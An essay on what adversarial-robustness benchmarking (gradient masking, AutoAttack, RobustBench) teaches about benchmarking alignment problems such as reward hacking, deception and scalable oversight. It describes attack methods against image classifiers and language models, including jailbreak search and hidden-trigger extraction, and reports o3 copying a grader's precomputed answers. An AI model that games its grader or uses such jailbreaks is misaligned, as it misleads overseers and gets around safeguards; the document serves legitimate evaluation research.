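# Lessons from adversarial robustness for turning alignment problems into benchmarks

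## Adversarial examples, benchmarks and three alignment problems

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies how models behave when someone chooses their inputs to make them fail. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers in both fields turn worries about how models might go wrong into problems precise enough to test, then publish benchmarks for them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and a protocol that let anyone compare methods by a number. Robustness researchers built such benchmarks first, and most of the defences they published later failed under better tests. Alignment researchers now want benchmarks for problems that are harder to define, and the robustness record is a close precedent.

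### How a worry became a formula

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues use this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), and it covers a spam email written to get past a filter as well as a doctored photograph. Most research has used the term more narrowly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change people could hardly see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

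To test a defence against such changes, a researcher needs a threat model, which is a written statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and abilities. Any claim that the defence is safe is relative to that threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence without one is often impossible to falsify, or trivial to falsify because an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another. In the usual image setting, the adversary wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and may alter the picture only slightly.

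"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change to an input that the rules allow, and a norm is the yardstick for that change. The most common yardstick, the ℓ∞ norm, looks only at the largest single alteration, so no colour value in the image may move by more than ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, the standard one for small photographs, therefore lets every value move by up to eight steps. The attacker's problem, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it, is then a maximization:

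maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's internal parameters. L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the model assigns the correct label a low probability. The maximum loss, averaged over a dataset, measures how badly the model does against the worst permitted attack. The defender tries to choose θ to make this average as small as possible, so the same expression describes both the attacker's goal and the defender's.

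Training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same kind of calculation on the picture's colour values, adjusting them to raise the loss. After each step, the algorithm pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit, then repeats. This is gradient ascent on the input, though researchers call it projected gradient descent, after the equivalent problem of lowering the negative of the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had earlier introduced the fast gradient sign method, a version that takes a single step of size ε.

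They also offered an explanation of why tiny changes do so much damage, which a small calculation can illustrate. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". An attacker can lower the total by reducing each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raising each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. (This ignores values already at the end of the scale.) Each shift lowers the total by only 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. A cat picture that scored +0.5 would then score −0.46 and be classified as a dog.

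Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down by 8/255, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. A model can therefore look steady under random noise and still fail under attack. The attacker's advantage also grows with the size of the picture. With twice the height and width, and weights of the same size, the attacker's same invisible shift to each value would move the score by nearly 3.9.

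The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, but the explanation is disputed for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output is less linear along the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than along a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. The attacks still work on deep networks. With a budget of 0.1, much larger than 8/255, Goodfellow and his co-authors raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10.

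Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search was too weak to find one, and the image counts as correct in both cases.

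RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and his co-authors built, reduces the guesswork with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The leading CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard in 2021 labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% of images under attack at a budget of 8/255. Researchers still use the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models there for CIFAR-10 at that budget, all published between 2018 and 2024.

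### What made the problem easy to benchmark

Mądry and colleagues recommended their formula partly because it gave researchers a clear goal and a quantitative measure. Two later papers, which warn that language models have made such work harder, describe the advantages of the image problem more fully. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compare the two settings on constraints, objectives, attacks, datasets, access to models and evaluation frameworks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to clear attack goals, simple models, a threat model as short as "8/255" and accuracy on a test set. Together, the two papers suggest five helpful properties of the image problem.

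- A clear goal. The attack has succeeded when the predicted label differs from the correct one, and no one has to interpret anything.
- A bounded adversary. Two papers that report results at 8/255 in the same norm are defending against the same set of changes.
- An automatic attack. Gradient ascent needs no fresh human idea for each picture. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and concluded that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to do much better.
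- A public dataset. The pictures already had labels, and anyone could download them.
- One number. Robust accuracy puts every model in a single ranking.

Reviewers can check a paper on such a problem without sharing the worry that motivates it, which probably helps explain why so much of this work was published at the main venues. Most of the models on RobustBench come from papers at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences.

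Securing some of these properties took work and required a compromise. The automatic attack is dependable only on certain kinds of model, so Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that give the attacker no usable gradient, behave randomly, or run their own optimization on each input. They preferred a reliable score for some defences to an unreliable score for all of them, and said they would lift the restrictions if a standard test for the rest appeared. That seems a reasonable trade, but it means that which ideas could compete depended on what the test could reliably evaluate.

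### Three alignment problems without the same advantages

Reward hacking means raising a measured score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing the intended task. A call-centre worker who earns a bonus for every ticket closed does this by closing tickets without solving anyone's problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a real case, in which OpenAI's model o3 had to search a large service log for matching records. The model came across a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grading system and copied them out. This took two steps, while searching the log would have taken about eight.

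Reward hacking lacks a bounded adversary and an automatic attack. The model under test is also the one looking for flaws, and no epsilon limits which flaws it may use. No known procedure fills the role of gradient ascent by finding the worst exploit a model is capable of, so a low rate of hacking could mean that the model behaves well or only that the test offers few chances to hack. The goal is also only partly clear. The answers that o3 copied were correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would have passed them. Thaman therefore scores correctness and integrity separately and detects exploits with fixed rules for six known kinds, but concedes that future models may find kinds the rules miss. Reward hacking does have a task set and a numerical score, which puts it closer to the robustness pattern than the other two problems.

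Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief in another party to serve a goal. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. A stick insect also misleads its observers, but it has no such expectation and cannot stop. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) draw this contrast in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to know when a language model's false statement is more like the bluff than the insect's camouflage.

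Detecting strategic deception lacks a clear goal, which makes the rest of a benchmark harder to build. Anyone can see from the output that a classifier has called a cat a dog, but to call a statement strategically deceptive, a researcher has to make a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Researchers disagree about how to establish either. Until they agree, critics can reasonably reject the labels in a public dataset of "deceptive" and "honest" transcripts, and so question a detector's accuracy on it. Researchers also haven't agreed on a bound on how a model may deceive, so they can't search automatically for the worst case.

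Scalable oversight refers to methods for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable system. A patient with no medical training faces an everyday version of this problem when deciding whether a surgeon's advice is sound. The term's emphasis has changed. Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with how often a system could consult people. Their robot could ask whether a stray object belonged to someone before throwing it away, but it could not ask every time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, focused instead on the judge's ability. It defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, and noted that no such systems yet existed to experiment on.

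The most important thing missing for an oversight benchmark is a public dataset. A benchmark needs correct answers, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that require scalable oversight. A task whose answer researchers already know lacks some of that difficulty. Researchers usually simulate it by choosing questions they can answer, withholding the answers from a weak judge, and measuring whether a procedure, such as a debate between two models, helps the judge find the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) turn this approach into a general scoring framework with software that others can use. They acknowledge that the framework relies on today's models, that the "dishonest" model argues for a false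 answer because the experimenters told it to, and that a procedure might do well only where the truth is already known.

### Proxies and drift

A set-up of this kind is a proxy, a measurable task that researchers study in place of a concern they cannot measure directly. The norm budget is also a proxy, standing in for "looks the same to a person", but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is a loose one. A viewer will hardly notice if a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms.

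A crude proxy can still be useful if it ranks outcomes in the right order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes this precise with the example of a household robot. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A robot rewarded for the number of clean rooms will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. In this example, a proxy can be hacked exactly when it reverses the true ranking of some pair of outcomes. This is hard for a research field to check because it seldom has the true values to compare.

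Work on a proxy drifts when it stops bearing on the concern that motivated it. Detecting drift therefore requires knowing the original concern, and for adversarial examples there were several. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to study them: to protect a system against real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. Higher robust accuracy might be progress towards human-like perception but irrelevant to protecting against real attackers. Carlini and colleagues also call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it because a model that fails even against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker.

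Researchers disagree about whether that defence carries over to alignment. Schwinn and colleagues blame stalled progress on vague objectives and loose evaluation, and want to split the large problem into smaller ones that are easier to measure. Gilmer and colleagues want anyone who proposes a set of rules for security research to give at least one convincing real situation that the rules describe. A third position is that even carefully specified early metrics for alignment should not be trusted as evidence that the underlying problem is shrinking. The disagreement is over how much researchers must understand about reward hacking, deception or oversight before it is worth trying to improve scores on a measure of it.

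## What ten years of robustness benchmarks produced

All three positions draw on the same history. Carlini's (2018) reading list, last updated in November 2019, links to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. By July 2024 he counted over 9,000. His full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. That list covers the whole topic, including attacks. Between 2018 and 2024, the best score on the field's main benchmark rose from 44% to about 74%, and roughly three-quarters of that rise came before 2021.

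For much of this period, robustness scores were unreliable. A defence could score well because it was hard to test, even if it was no harder to fool, and its designers often failed to notice.

### How gradient masking works

The standard attack depends on the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to raise the loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves the attack without a useful gradient. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but the attack no longer finds them.

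The linear cat-and-dog classifier from the earlier calculation can show how this happens. Suppose its designer adds a defence that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. This seems sensible because rounding should remove small changes.

1. The attack computes how the score would respond to a tiny movement in each colour value. Because of the rounding, almost every tiny movement leaves the score exactly where it was, so the gradient is zero.
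2. A zero gradient gives the attack no direction to move in. It stays at the original picture and finds no adversarial example.
3. The designer counts the picture as correctly classified under attack, and reports a robust accuracy close to the accuracy on unaltered pictures.
4. A second attacker, who knows about the rounding, computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent and then shifts every value by eight steps, as before. About half the values cross a rounding boundary and jump by 16 steps, while the other half do not move. The average shift is still eight steps, so the total still falls by about 0.96 and the cat still becomes a dog.

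The second attacker uses the simplest case of a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). They run the real defence to compute the model's answer, but replace the hard-to-differentiate component with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually succeeds.

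Rounding is only one way to mask a gradient. Some defences transform the picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many draws. Other defences run a long repeated computation on the picture, and the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large as it passes back through the repetitions. To attack these, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in different variables so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the repeated computation.

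Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities, and if the scores are very large, the correct class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by the same constant restores the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this to a published CIFAR-10 model on which the standard attack had been almost useless, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

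Athalye and colleagues listed results that should make a researcher suspicious, because a properly working attack would not produce them. An attack that takes one large step should not beat an attack that takes many small ones. Someone who can only query the model should not do better than someone who can read its parameters. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should succeed every time. These checks take little effort, though they warn that the checks may not catch every case.

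### Two rounds of re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Using the threat model set out in each paper, they broke six of the seven completely and the last one partly. The six had accuracies between 0% and 9% when tested without any adversarial training their designers had added. The partly broken defence, which its designers had tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%.

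The obvious remedy was adaptive evaluation, in which the test is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the defences had improved along with the testing, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent ones from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

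The attacks got around all thirteen defences. Most of the defences added no robustness, because a better attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen teams that designed the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected to find undeniable progress. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack. He was worried that the defences failed in the same way as earlier ones, by making gradient ascent difficult, and that the papers argued at length that they were not doing this. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Sometimes the attack also maximized the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would have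 missed adversarial examples. All the tools for a better test already existed, and the successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas and left out those they expected to fail for the same reason, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how many defences fail overall. But they reported every defence they had chosen, and expert reviewers had accepted all of them. That is enough to conclude that by 2020 neither peer review nor defence authors' own adaptive attacks reliably distinguished a working defence from a broken one.

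### A one-character change

Four years later, a flawed evaluation could still get through review. Carlini (2024) showed an example to alignment researchers in Vienna in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he offered as a cautionary tale. The organisers' summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), dates the event to 21 July 2024, but their list of sessions, *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, dates the talk to 20 July.

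He had recorded himself running the code for a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The defended model classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack, accuracy on the pictures he tested rose to about 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so he reversed the direction of the search by changing one character, and accuracy under attack fell to about 5%.

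Carlini did not name the defence in the talk. The details fit Sabre, whose history he gives in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). He first found a bug in Sabre's evaluation code, and correcting one line brought the robust accuracy to 0%. The designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. Correcting another line lowered that version's robust accuracy below the baseline. He broke their third version too. They then released a fourth, which he broke by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

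In the talk, he called the demonstration an anecdote with a sample of one and anticipated the complaint that anybody can find a bad paper. So he also looked at the leaderboard, to judge the field by its best work.

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. It was meant to let other people run the same strong attack on every defence, instead of relying on designers to attack their own defences well.

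Two of the four are improved versions of projected gradient descent. In the ordinary version, a researcher must choose how far the attack moves at each step, and a bad choice makes the defence look strong. Croce and Hein's versions start with steps twice the size of the budget. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resume from the best point found so far. One maximizes the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the overall size of the raw scores, which deals with the accidental masking described above. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs on up to 5,000 queries per picture and no gradient, so a defence that merely hides its gradient may still fail.

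Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version that used slightly more compute than the basic one gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and for 13 models even the basic version lowered the reported figure by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

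Tramèr and colleagues had concluded only weeks earlier that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The two claims are compatible only if the automatic test is used only on defences it can handle, which is why the RobustBench leaderboard restricts entries. The leaderboard also has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which records any lower figure from a tailored attack. The gap between the columns can be large. One entry, a network with an unusual layer based on differential equations, scores 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under a stronger test. Another, k-winners-take-all, was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the picture scramble the gradient. It scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer run of two of AutoAttack's component attacks.

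The table shows each year's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255. The values are the "best known robust accuracy" entries on the RobustBench leaderboard as of 2 April 2026.

| Year of the paper | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
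| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| 2025 | no entries | |
| 2026, to April | no entries | |

Carlini told the Vienna audience that the early part of this curve had made him optimistic. Anyone who extended the line from 2020 would have expected about 90% by 2024. Instead, he said, the field plateaued.

"Plateau" describes 2020 to 2022 well, when the record moved by less than one point, but it slightly understates progress over the next two years, which added about seven. Those later gains came with much greater scale. The 2023 leader trained on 50 million additional synthetic images and the 2024 leader on 300 million, while CIFAR-10 itself provides 50,000 for training. The record rose by nearly 22 points in the two years to 2020 and by about 8 in the next four, during which the number of papers more than tripled. The attack still fools the best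 model on the list on more than one in five of the pictures it otherwise gets right, using changes too small for most people to notice.

The empty rows are harder to interpret. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 leader in first place. Researchers may have been unable to beat it, or they may have lost interest in the leaderboard, since Rando and colleagues report that research on adversarial machine learning has shifted towards language models. The evidence for a plateau is therefore the slow progress from 2020 to 2024, when researchers were certainly still trying.

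The scores also don't show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* compares the models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones that weren't trained to resist attacks. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, and the ten most robust models fall short of that by an average of nearly six points. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average shortfall across the CIFAR-10 entries at this budget is 7.6 points. The paper also names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, using its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. A tailored attack has since lowered that to 73.10%, which puts it second, so even a careful user of the leaderboard can rely on the column with the higher score.

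### How the field grew without solving its problem

In 2020, Carlini gave several reasons why good conferences kept accepting broken defences. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people without a security background. Checking someone else's test is even harder, and too few reviewers could do it. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers at a time.

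That volume matters because even very good reviewers will miss some defences that don't work. If a conference receives 75 such defences and its reviewers have a 95% chance of catching each one, about four will still be published. The next group of authors then has to compete with those papers' excellent numbers.

Authors also have little reason to test their own work hard, though Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. A good attack takes time, and it will most likely break a defence they may have spent six months building, leaving them with a negative result that is difficult to publish.

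The way the field measures robustness adds to the problem, because reported robust accuracy is an upper bound and a weaker test can only raise it. Two teams might build equally poor defences. One tests for an afternoon and reports 60%, while the other tests for a month, finds that the true figure is close to zero, and has nothing to publish. Conferences that select for high scores therefore also tend to select for weak tests, even if every researcher is honest.

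According to Carlini, reviewers' expectations made matters worse. A defence seemed to need strong results against every kind of attacker to be accepted, and good papers with narrower claims were rejected. He thought any paper making such broad claims was wrong.

Correcting the record was slower. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. This favours the critics when they examine a single defence, and Carlini told the Vienna audience that he could assess a new one in two days. But he and three colleagues spent two months on the thirteen defences of 2020, a small fraction of what one conference received, and the designers of a broken defence can always release another version, as Sabre's did. Critics also get little credit for this work once the lesson is familiar. Athalye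 and colleagues had a new phenomenon to describe, and ICML published their paper. Breaking one more defence with known tools helps anyone who might have relied on it, but it probably does less for a career than proposing a new defence.

The leaderboard solved part of this. Its organisers run the attack themselves, and anyone can submit a stronger one. But entering the leaderboard is much easier than addressing the worry that started the field. A new entry needs a model that scores well at 8/255, but it doesn't need a real system that somebody might attack in this way. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised this omission in 2018. Carlini told his audience that nobody was going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, his opening example, and that he cared about the mistake as a sign of something more basic about machine learning. *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (Carlini, 2024) observed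 that a decade of research had had little practical impact, and that the largest models of the time used neither adversarial training nor the other leading defence against adversarial examples.

Carlini also raised a less critical explanation for the slow progress, which is that the problem may just have been too hard. The rules give the attacker complete knowledge of the model and let every pixel change. Incentives can't fully explain the slow progress, because the organisers of RobustBench test the leading models independently, and those models improved slowly too. The record seems to have risen slowly more because of the problem's difficulty, though incentives are the better explanation for why so many papers claimed results well beyond it.

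### What the work did achieve

An ordinary network on the leaderboard correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 0.0% of pictures altered by an attack. Compared with 0.0%, 73.71% is a large improvement, and nearly all of it comes from adversarial training, which implements Mądry and colleagues' formula. At each step, the algorithm attacks the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it classifies the altered pictures correctly.

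Adversarial training has also held up. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including Mądry and colleagues'. They found no sign of masked gradients in it and measured its accuracy under attack at 47%. After years of stronger attacks, its accuracy on the 2026 leaderboard is 44.04%. Most defences from the same period lost almost all their accuracy under the first serious test.

With a certified defence, the designer avoids the arms race by proving that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given picture. The share of pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy that no later attack can overturn. One model on the leaderboard has a proof for 32.24% of the test pictures and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. This guarantee comes with a severe loss of ordinary accuracy, since the same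 model gets only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right. For most networks, the provable figure is also far below the accuracy measured under attack, which is why Croce and colleagues left lower bounds out of their ranking. A certificate also offers no protection against an attacker who makes changes outside the budget.

The field also became much better at testing. Every designer whose work Tramèr and colleagues examined had published the code or supplied it on request, which made the re-evaluations far easier. Later corrections were also smaller once the field had a common test. In 2018 a better attack typically reduced a published defence's accuracy under attack to near zero. MeanSparse, which came out in 2024 with an AutoAttack score, lost about two points to a tailored attack. This comparison makes the benchmark look somewhat better than it is, because entries to RobustBench have to meet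 its restrictions, and the one-character demonstration also concerned a 2024 paper. Even so, the comparison suggests that a shared attack run by outsiders can make most leaderboard scores roughly believable.

Some researchers also count benefits other than robustness itself. Croce and colleagues point out that robust models have proved useful outside security, for example in adapting a model to a new task or making its workings easier to interpret. In his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini went through the previous three years of defences conference by conference and marked nearly all of them as broken. He then returned to several of those conferences and named what each had taught the field, including gradient masking and the finding that adversarial examples carry over between models. He proposed judging progress by how much researchers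 learn rather than how much robustness they gain. The decade looks better by that standard, although he added that the field had learned less than he had hoped.

Lessons about testing did not automatically carry over to newer systems. In 2025, the strong results reported for published language model defences again largely disappeared when the defences were re-tested under adaptive evaluation.

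## The case for small, measurable sub-problems

Schwinn and colleagues warned in February 2025 that research on language models risked repeating the cycle of flawed defences and late corrections. They blame most of the earlier trouble on researchers who chased benchmark scores without rigorous tests or clear criteria for success. Even on the precisely defined image problem, researchers believed wrong scores for years, so anyone who starts with a vaguer problem should expect to do worse. On this view, researchers should look for parts of the new problems that they can measure as well as they could measure robustness to small changes in an image.

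### What became harder to measure

Schwinn and colleagues call the new problem adversarial alignment, meaning a model's ability to behave as intended when someone attacks it through its inputs. The table summarizes their comparison with image classifiers as of early 2025.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the attacker | A norm budget, tractable but incomplete | None |
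| Objective | Clear, such as a wrong label | Robustness tangled up with alignment |
| Automatic attacks | Generally reliable | Weak |
| Datasets | Standardized | Different notions of harm mixed together |
| Access to models | Usually full, with open code | Often only through a company's interface |
| Evaluation | Shared frameworks | Settings vary between papers |

The row on objectives matters most to their argument. A developer decides how a model should behave, and robustness is whether the model keeps behaving that way under attack. A benchmark that looks only at the final output measures the developer's decision and the model's robustness together. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may copy text for anyone who asks. Their poor scores reflect a design choice,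 but the benchmark averages them into its figure for robustness.

Researchers also lose an easy check on their evaluations when they move from image classifiers to language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always beat a classifier. Attackers of language models can already type anything, yet the automatic attacks of the time often failed even against models with no added defence, and people writing prompts by hand did better. A failed automatic attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was safe, even when the attack had no limits.

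Schwinn and colleagues also doubted that outsiders would keep correcting false claims about defences. Researchers had broken more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks, but doing the same for language models takes far more resources. The 2025 re-tests suggest that Schwinn and colleagues were too pessimistic, at least about some defences.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers then tested how much the loose settings matter. They ran a standard attack on one of Meta's Llama models and varied details that a paper might not mention, such as numerical precision and prompt formatting. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups, but fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's text.

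Small datasets add more uncertainty. Commonly used ones contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 requests out of 150, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. A ten-point gap between two defences, each tested on its own sample of 150, could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, as in CIFAR-10, the same interval would narrow to about one percentage point either side.

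### Jailbreaks and unlearning

Rando and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis. They reviewed six areas of research on attacks and concluded that the problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Jailbreaks and unlearning are good examples because each can be compared with a simpler, earlier problem.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a language model's safeguards, usually to obtain something harmful. With image classifiers, the norm budget kept the altered picture close to the original, which ruled out uninteresting attacks such as swapping in a different photograph. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because the model should refuse to give the harmful answer whatever the prompt. Almost any text is therefore a legitimate attack, though some prompts seem too trivial to count, such as one that supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat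 it. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Searching for attacks is also harder. An attacker can't change a word by a small fraction the way they can change a colour value by 8/255, so gradients are a much poorer guide. Automatic attacks usually look for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with something like "Sure, I can help you with that". Beyer and colleagues point out that the model can begin this way and still give a safe answer.

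Scoring the replies is no easier, since "harmful" has no formal definition. Early papers searched for stock phrases, and most later ones use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues observe that a defence could get a perfect score by running the same judge on every reply and blocking whatever it flags, while still letting through every harmful reply that the judge fails to recognize. The choice of judge also affects the results. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found disagreements of up to 25% for particular attacks.

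Unlearning began as a well-defined task. Suppose a patient withdraws permission for a hospital to use her record. The hospital wants a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the record, and there are exact methods for producing it. A tester can check the result by trying to infer from the model's behaviour whether the record was in the training data.

Developers of language models want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can list the training documents responsible. A model might know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and fan discussions without having trained on the book. Training a second model without the subject, for comparison, is very expensive. Even if the model stops answering questions about the subject, its parameters may still contain knowledge that an attacker could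 recover with a little further training. A benchmark for unlearning a subject has to define three things that the original task already defined: what counts as the subject, what counts as removal and what the attacker may do.

### Sub-problems that researchers could score

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying one harm at a time. A benchmark might test only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Such a benchmark would leave out most of what people fear from language models, but research groups could at least agree on whether an attack had worked.

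One proposed benchmark uses a hidden key. A researcher trains a model to withhold a secret unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, then tests whether attack algorithms can extract the secret. Unlike in the image benchmarks, the researcher knows that a successful attack exists, so if an algorithm fails, it is because its search didn't find the attack. The test also needs no judge, because the secret either appears in the output or doesn't. However, a planted trigger could be far harder to find than the phrasings that work on ordinary models, so an algorithm might fail this test and still be good at jailbreaking.

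Other proposals are meant to make results comparable. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to work mainly on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a company can change its model without notice. If an attack stops working on a company's model, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the company added a filter. When researchers need a commercial model, its owner could keep a fixed version available for a guaranteed period. The paper also calls for shared leaderboards and for reviewers to discourage attacks without public code.

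Rando and colleagues give two good reasons to study attacks, to expose a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding, and they want each paper to state its reason. A demonstration that a widely used product gives out dangerous instructions is valuable even if nobody can quantify the danger. A paper that seeks understanding should pick a formal problem narrow enough to study rigorously. One cause of broken defences was that reviewers expected strong results against every kind of attacker. Declaring a scientific purpose would help with this by letting an author make a narrow claim and defend it.

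Schwinn and colleagues also promised to revisit their argument a year or more after publication, and invited supporters and critics to help judge whether their proposals had been useful.

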